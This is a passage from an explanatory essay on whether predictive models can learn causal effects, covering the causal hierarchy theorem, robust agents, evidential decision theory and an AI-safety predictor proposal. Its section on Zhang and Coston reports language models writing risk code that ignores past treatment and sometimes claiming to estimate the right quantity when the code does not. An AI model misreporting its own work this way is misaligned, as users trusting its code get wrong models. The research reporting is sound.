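The theorem applies to a predictor of any size, because it already assumes complete information about the lower level. More computing power can't recover a distinction that the data don't contain. But the theorem doesn't rule out the methods in the previous section, which add assumptions such as the absence of unmeasured confounding.

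Even if the records contain every variable that matters, choosing which ones to adjust for takes causal knowledge, as in Cartwright's Berkeley example. The blog post *Are predictive models enough?* applies this to a model that correctly predicts every variable from all the others. The model contains the information needed to estimate a treatment's effect, but adjusting for every other variable doesn't generally give the right estimate.

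The post's real example is a study of heart disease and perfluoroalkyl compounds, a group of industrial chemicals. The analysis adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight, but the chemicals could cause heart disease by changing any of these. This is like holding platelet count fixed when estimating the effect of chemotherapy on clots. The post also points out that an analyst can estimate a treatment's average effect from a randomised trial without a good predictive model of how patients' other features affect the outcome.

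### Learning from experiments and text

If its training data includes randomised experiments, a predictor can learn the difference between the treated and untreated patients in them like any other pattern. But the data must indicate which records came from an experiment.

In the earlier hospital example, doctors gave a drug mostly to severe cases, and 58% of treated patients survived, compared with 72% of untreated ones, even though the drug raised survival from 60% to 70%. Suppose the hospital now adds a trial with 500 patients in each group, of whom 350 survive with the drug and 300 without it. If the predictor pools these patients with the 2,000 in the ordinary records, it will predict survival of 930/1,500, or 62%, with the drug and 1,020/1,500, or 68%, without it, so the drug will still look harmful. If the data also mark which patients were in the trial, the predictor can give the correct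 figures of 70% with the drug and 60% without it, but only if the person using it knows to request the forecast for trial patients.

This reply also assumes that the new action and the new patients resemble those in an experiment. Intensive control of blood sugar, for instance, went beyond what earlier trials had tested, and more patients died than under standard treatment.

Language models can also learn about causes from text. Textbooks explain that barometers don't cause storms, and journals describe the results of trials. A model that predicts such text well can learn causal facts that nobody could recover from a table of measurements. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the text contains information from the higher levels.

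But a model can learn causal facts from text only if someone has already discovered them and the text is right. Before the Lp(a)HORIZON trial, most cardiologists expected that lowering Lp(a) would prevent heart attacks. A model trained on everything they wrote would probably have predicted the same, and training it on more papers of the same kind would have been a poor substitute for running the trial.

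### Do adaptable agents need a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal, including a program that classifies patients.

They measure how well an agent does by its *regret*, the difference between the best expected payoff available and the payoff it can expect from its own decisions:

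regret = E[payoff under the best policy] − E[payoff under the agent's policy].

The changes are interventions on the agent's surroundings, such as fixing a variable at one value, shifting it by a constant, or doing one of these with some probability. The agent knows which change has happened but can't retrain. If it always makes the best decision after every such change, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, the observer can reconstruct an approximate version, which may leave out weak links.

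The fever example shows in simplified form how the reconstruction works. An agent decides whether to reserve a hospital bed for a randomly chosen person, which is worthwhile if the person's risk of illness is above 5%. The agent learns that a drug has removed everyone's fever. If fever is an effect of the illness, the risk is still 10% and the agent should reserve the bed. If fever caused the illness, the risk would fall to 2.4% and the agent shouldn't reserve it. An agent that reliably makes the right choice must somehow distinguish the two cases.

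The observer can also work out the size of the risk. Suppose the agent learns that, with probability p, a cure has removed the illness from everyone. The remaining risk is 0.10 × (1 − p), which drops below 5% when p passes one half. The observer sees the agent stop reserving beds at that point and can calculate that the original risk was 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 10%. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

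The paper tests the approach on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. It also cites earlier work on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match. This suggests that training for prediction can produce something like a causal model, at least for a game with fixed rules.

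The theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. It implies that an agent with this ability must have causal knowledge, but not that more training will give an agent that ability. Richens and Everitt state that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. A predictor trained only on the treatment and recovery records above therefore couldn't be robust in their sense, however large it was.

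The proof also assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and few real systems have passed a test close to that. It covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as reserving a bed or carrying an umbrella. It doesn't cover choosing a treatment that changes the patient's health. Richens and Everitt expected that they could extend the result to such decisions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means that a decision affects the payoff by changing the surroundings.

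### The tickle defence

Philosophers have a related argument about whether good decisions require causal beliefs. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. It ranks each action a by

Σ P(outcome | a) × value of the outcome,

summed over the possible outcomes. Causal decision theory replaces this probability with one that reflects what the action would bring about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the outcome's probability should depend on the action causally and not merely as evidence.

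The evidential rule seems to lead to a bad choice about the fever drug. In the earlier records where only feverish people took it, taking the drug was associated with a 47% risk of illness instead of 2.4%. Under the rule, this higher risk seems to be a reason to avoid the drug, even though the drug would make a feverish person more comfortable.

The philosopher Ellery Eells offered a reply known as the *tickle defence*. People usually know something about why they are inclined to act, and this knowledge, the "tickle", already contains the bad news. Someone who knows they have a fever already has a 47% chance of being ill. If fever is the only link between illness and taking the drug, then

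P(ill | fever, takes drug) = P(ill | fever, doesn't take drug) = 0.47.

Taking the drug is no longer a bad sign, so the person can take it for comfort. The same calculation gives no reason to expect the drug to cure the illness, even though people with a normal temperature are usually at low risk. The person reaches the causal theorist's answer without mentioning causes, by conditioning on everything they know, including why they are taking the drug.

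*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* makes a similar point about an imaginary world where smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. In that world, someone who doesn't smoke because they dislike tobacco has evidence that their risk is lower, but someone who enjoys smoking and gives it up to avoid cancer is as likely to get it as a lifelong smoker.

A causal theorist can answer that people don't always know their reasons. Suppose that, among the 170 people with a fever, illness also makes people slightly anxious without their noticing, and anxious people are more likely to take the drug. Say 60 of the 80 ill people and 40 of the 90 well people take it.

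| People with a fever | Ill | Well | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Don't take it | 20 | 50 | 29% |

A person who conditions on having a fever would still find that taking the drug predicts a worse outcome. They might then avoid it for no good reason, since the true risk is 47% whether the doctor gives the drug to everyone or to nobody. The tickle defence requires people to know whatever links their choice to the outcome, which is much the same as assuming no unmeasured confounding.

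An evidential theorist can plausibly reply that someone who has just worked through this table isn't choosing the way the people in it did, so the 60% and 29% don't apply to them. But that person then needs another way to decide which statistics do apply, and the obvious one is to ask what influenced the earlier choices and whether it also influences their own. That is a causal question, even if the answer is expressed as a conditional probability.

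Philosophers still disagree about how far the defence works. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, with the right account of deliberation, people can break the misleading correlations by examining their own beliefs and desires. The problem for a hospital's model is more practical, because medical records rarely include everything that influenced a doctor's or patient's choice.

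### Do language models account for past treatment?

Recent language models were trained on a great deal of text about causal inference, so testing them can show whether a powerful predictor applies such knowledge without being told to. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk. In each of three settings, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, as intensive care did for pneumonia patients with asthma.

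The settings were child welfare, healthcare and employment. In child welfare, for example, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They need to know the child's risk if nobody investigates, but many children in the records had received an investigation and possibly services. So the code had to estimate E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention, instead of E[Y | X]. Zhang and Coston accepted any of three standard methods, including fitting the model to untreated cases.

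The researchers used seven versions of the request, from one with no hint to one that stated the target, the assumption behind it and the method. Each model answered every version 30 times for each dataset, giving 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the responses without running the code. One of the researchers also graded samples of the responses, and the two sets of grades for the code nearly always matched. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method.

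| Information in the request | Models | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Six older | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| | Five newer | 23% | 78% | 2% |
| How decisions affect outcomes and how people will use the predictions | Six older | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Six older | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

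The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could handle the problem when the request described the situation in plain language, without causal notation, but they often failed to when the request left that description out. They did better on the employment data, which come from a job-training study that is famous in causal inference. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the models' training data included text about the study.

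The rates without a hint were low partly because the request was ambiguous. Someone who asks for a risk model without saying what it is for may want E[Y | X], as an insurer would. Ignoring treatment would also usually matter least in the healthcare setting, because only about 0.9% of patients had been enrolled in the programme. Even so, a careful analyst would ask what the predictions were for, or at least point out the difference.

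Many of the newer models' responses pointed out the problem but left the code unchanged. Without a hint, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. In one employment response, the code trained a model on everyone's earnings, and the explanation then stated that the model did not estimate earnings without job training. Of the 86 such child-welfare responses, 63 included an explicit warning that the predictions weren't for outcomes without intervention. A user who ran the code without reading the explanation would get the wrong model and miss any warning.

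Worse, some responses included a claim to estimate the right quantity when their code didn't. Among the older models, 8.1% of responses to the three requests that described the context contained a misleading claim, nearly always of this kind, compared with 0.15% for the newer models. When the request was to train only on untreated cases, only 21% of the newer models' suitable responses and 2% of the older models' stated an assumption that makes this valid.

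These mistakes matter more if people trust the models' choices. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices, including those about outcome measures and comparison methods.

The study tests whether models recognise one well-known problem, not whether they can discover causes. Gogleva and colleagues' 2026 experiments with simulated organisms came closer to testing discovery. Language models again did much better when the prompt included part of the reasoning.

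### Forecasting the effects of a forecast

A predictor used for decisions must also account for the effects of its own answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that forecasts these effects but is never rewarded for causing them. Its training depends only on a fixed set of data and prior assumptions. Before the system releases an answer, a separate check uses the predictor to estimate the chance that releasing it would cause a specified harm. The system withholds the answer if this chance is too much higher than the chance of harm from giving no answer.

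This treats releasing a prediction as an action with consequences of its own. In the radiotherapy example, the check would compare deaths if the medical centre saw the survival forecasts with deaths if it didn't. To get this right, the predictor would have to take into account that the centre would stop treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and that radiotherapy helps those patients. But every past patient at the centre had received radiotherapy, so the predictor couldn't learn from the centre's records how much the treatment helped. It would need trials or other outside evidence.

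Bengio and colleagues accept this kind of limit. Their safety argument compares the predictor with the best conclusions one could draw from its data, not with the truth, and does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data.
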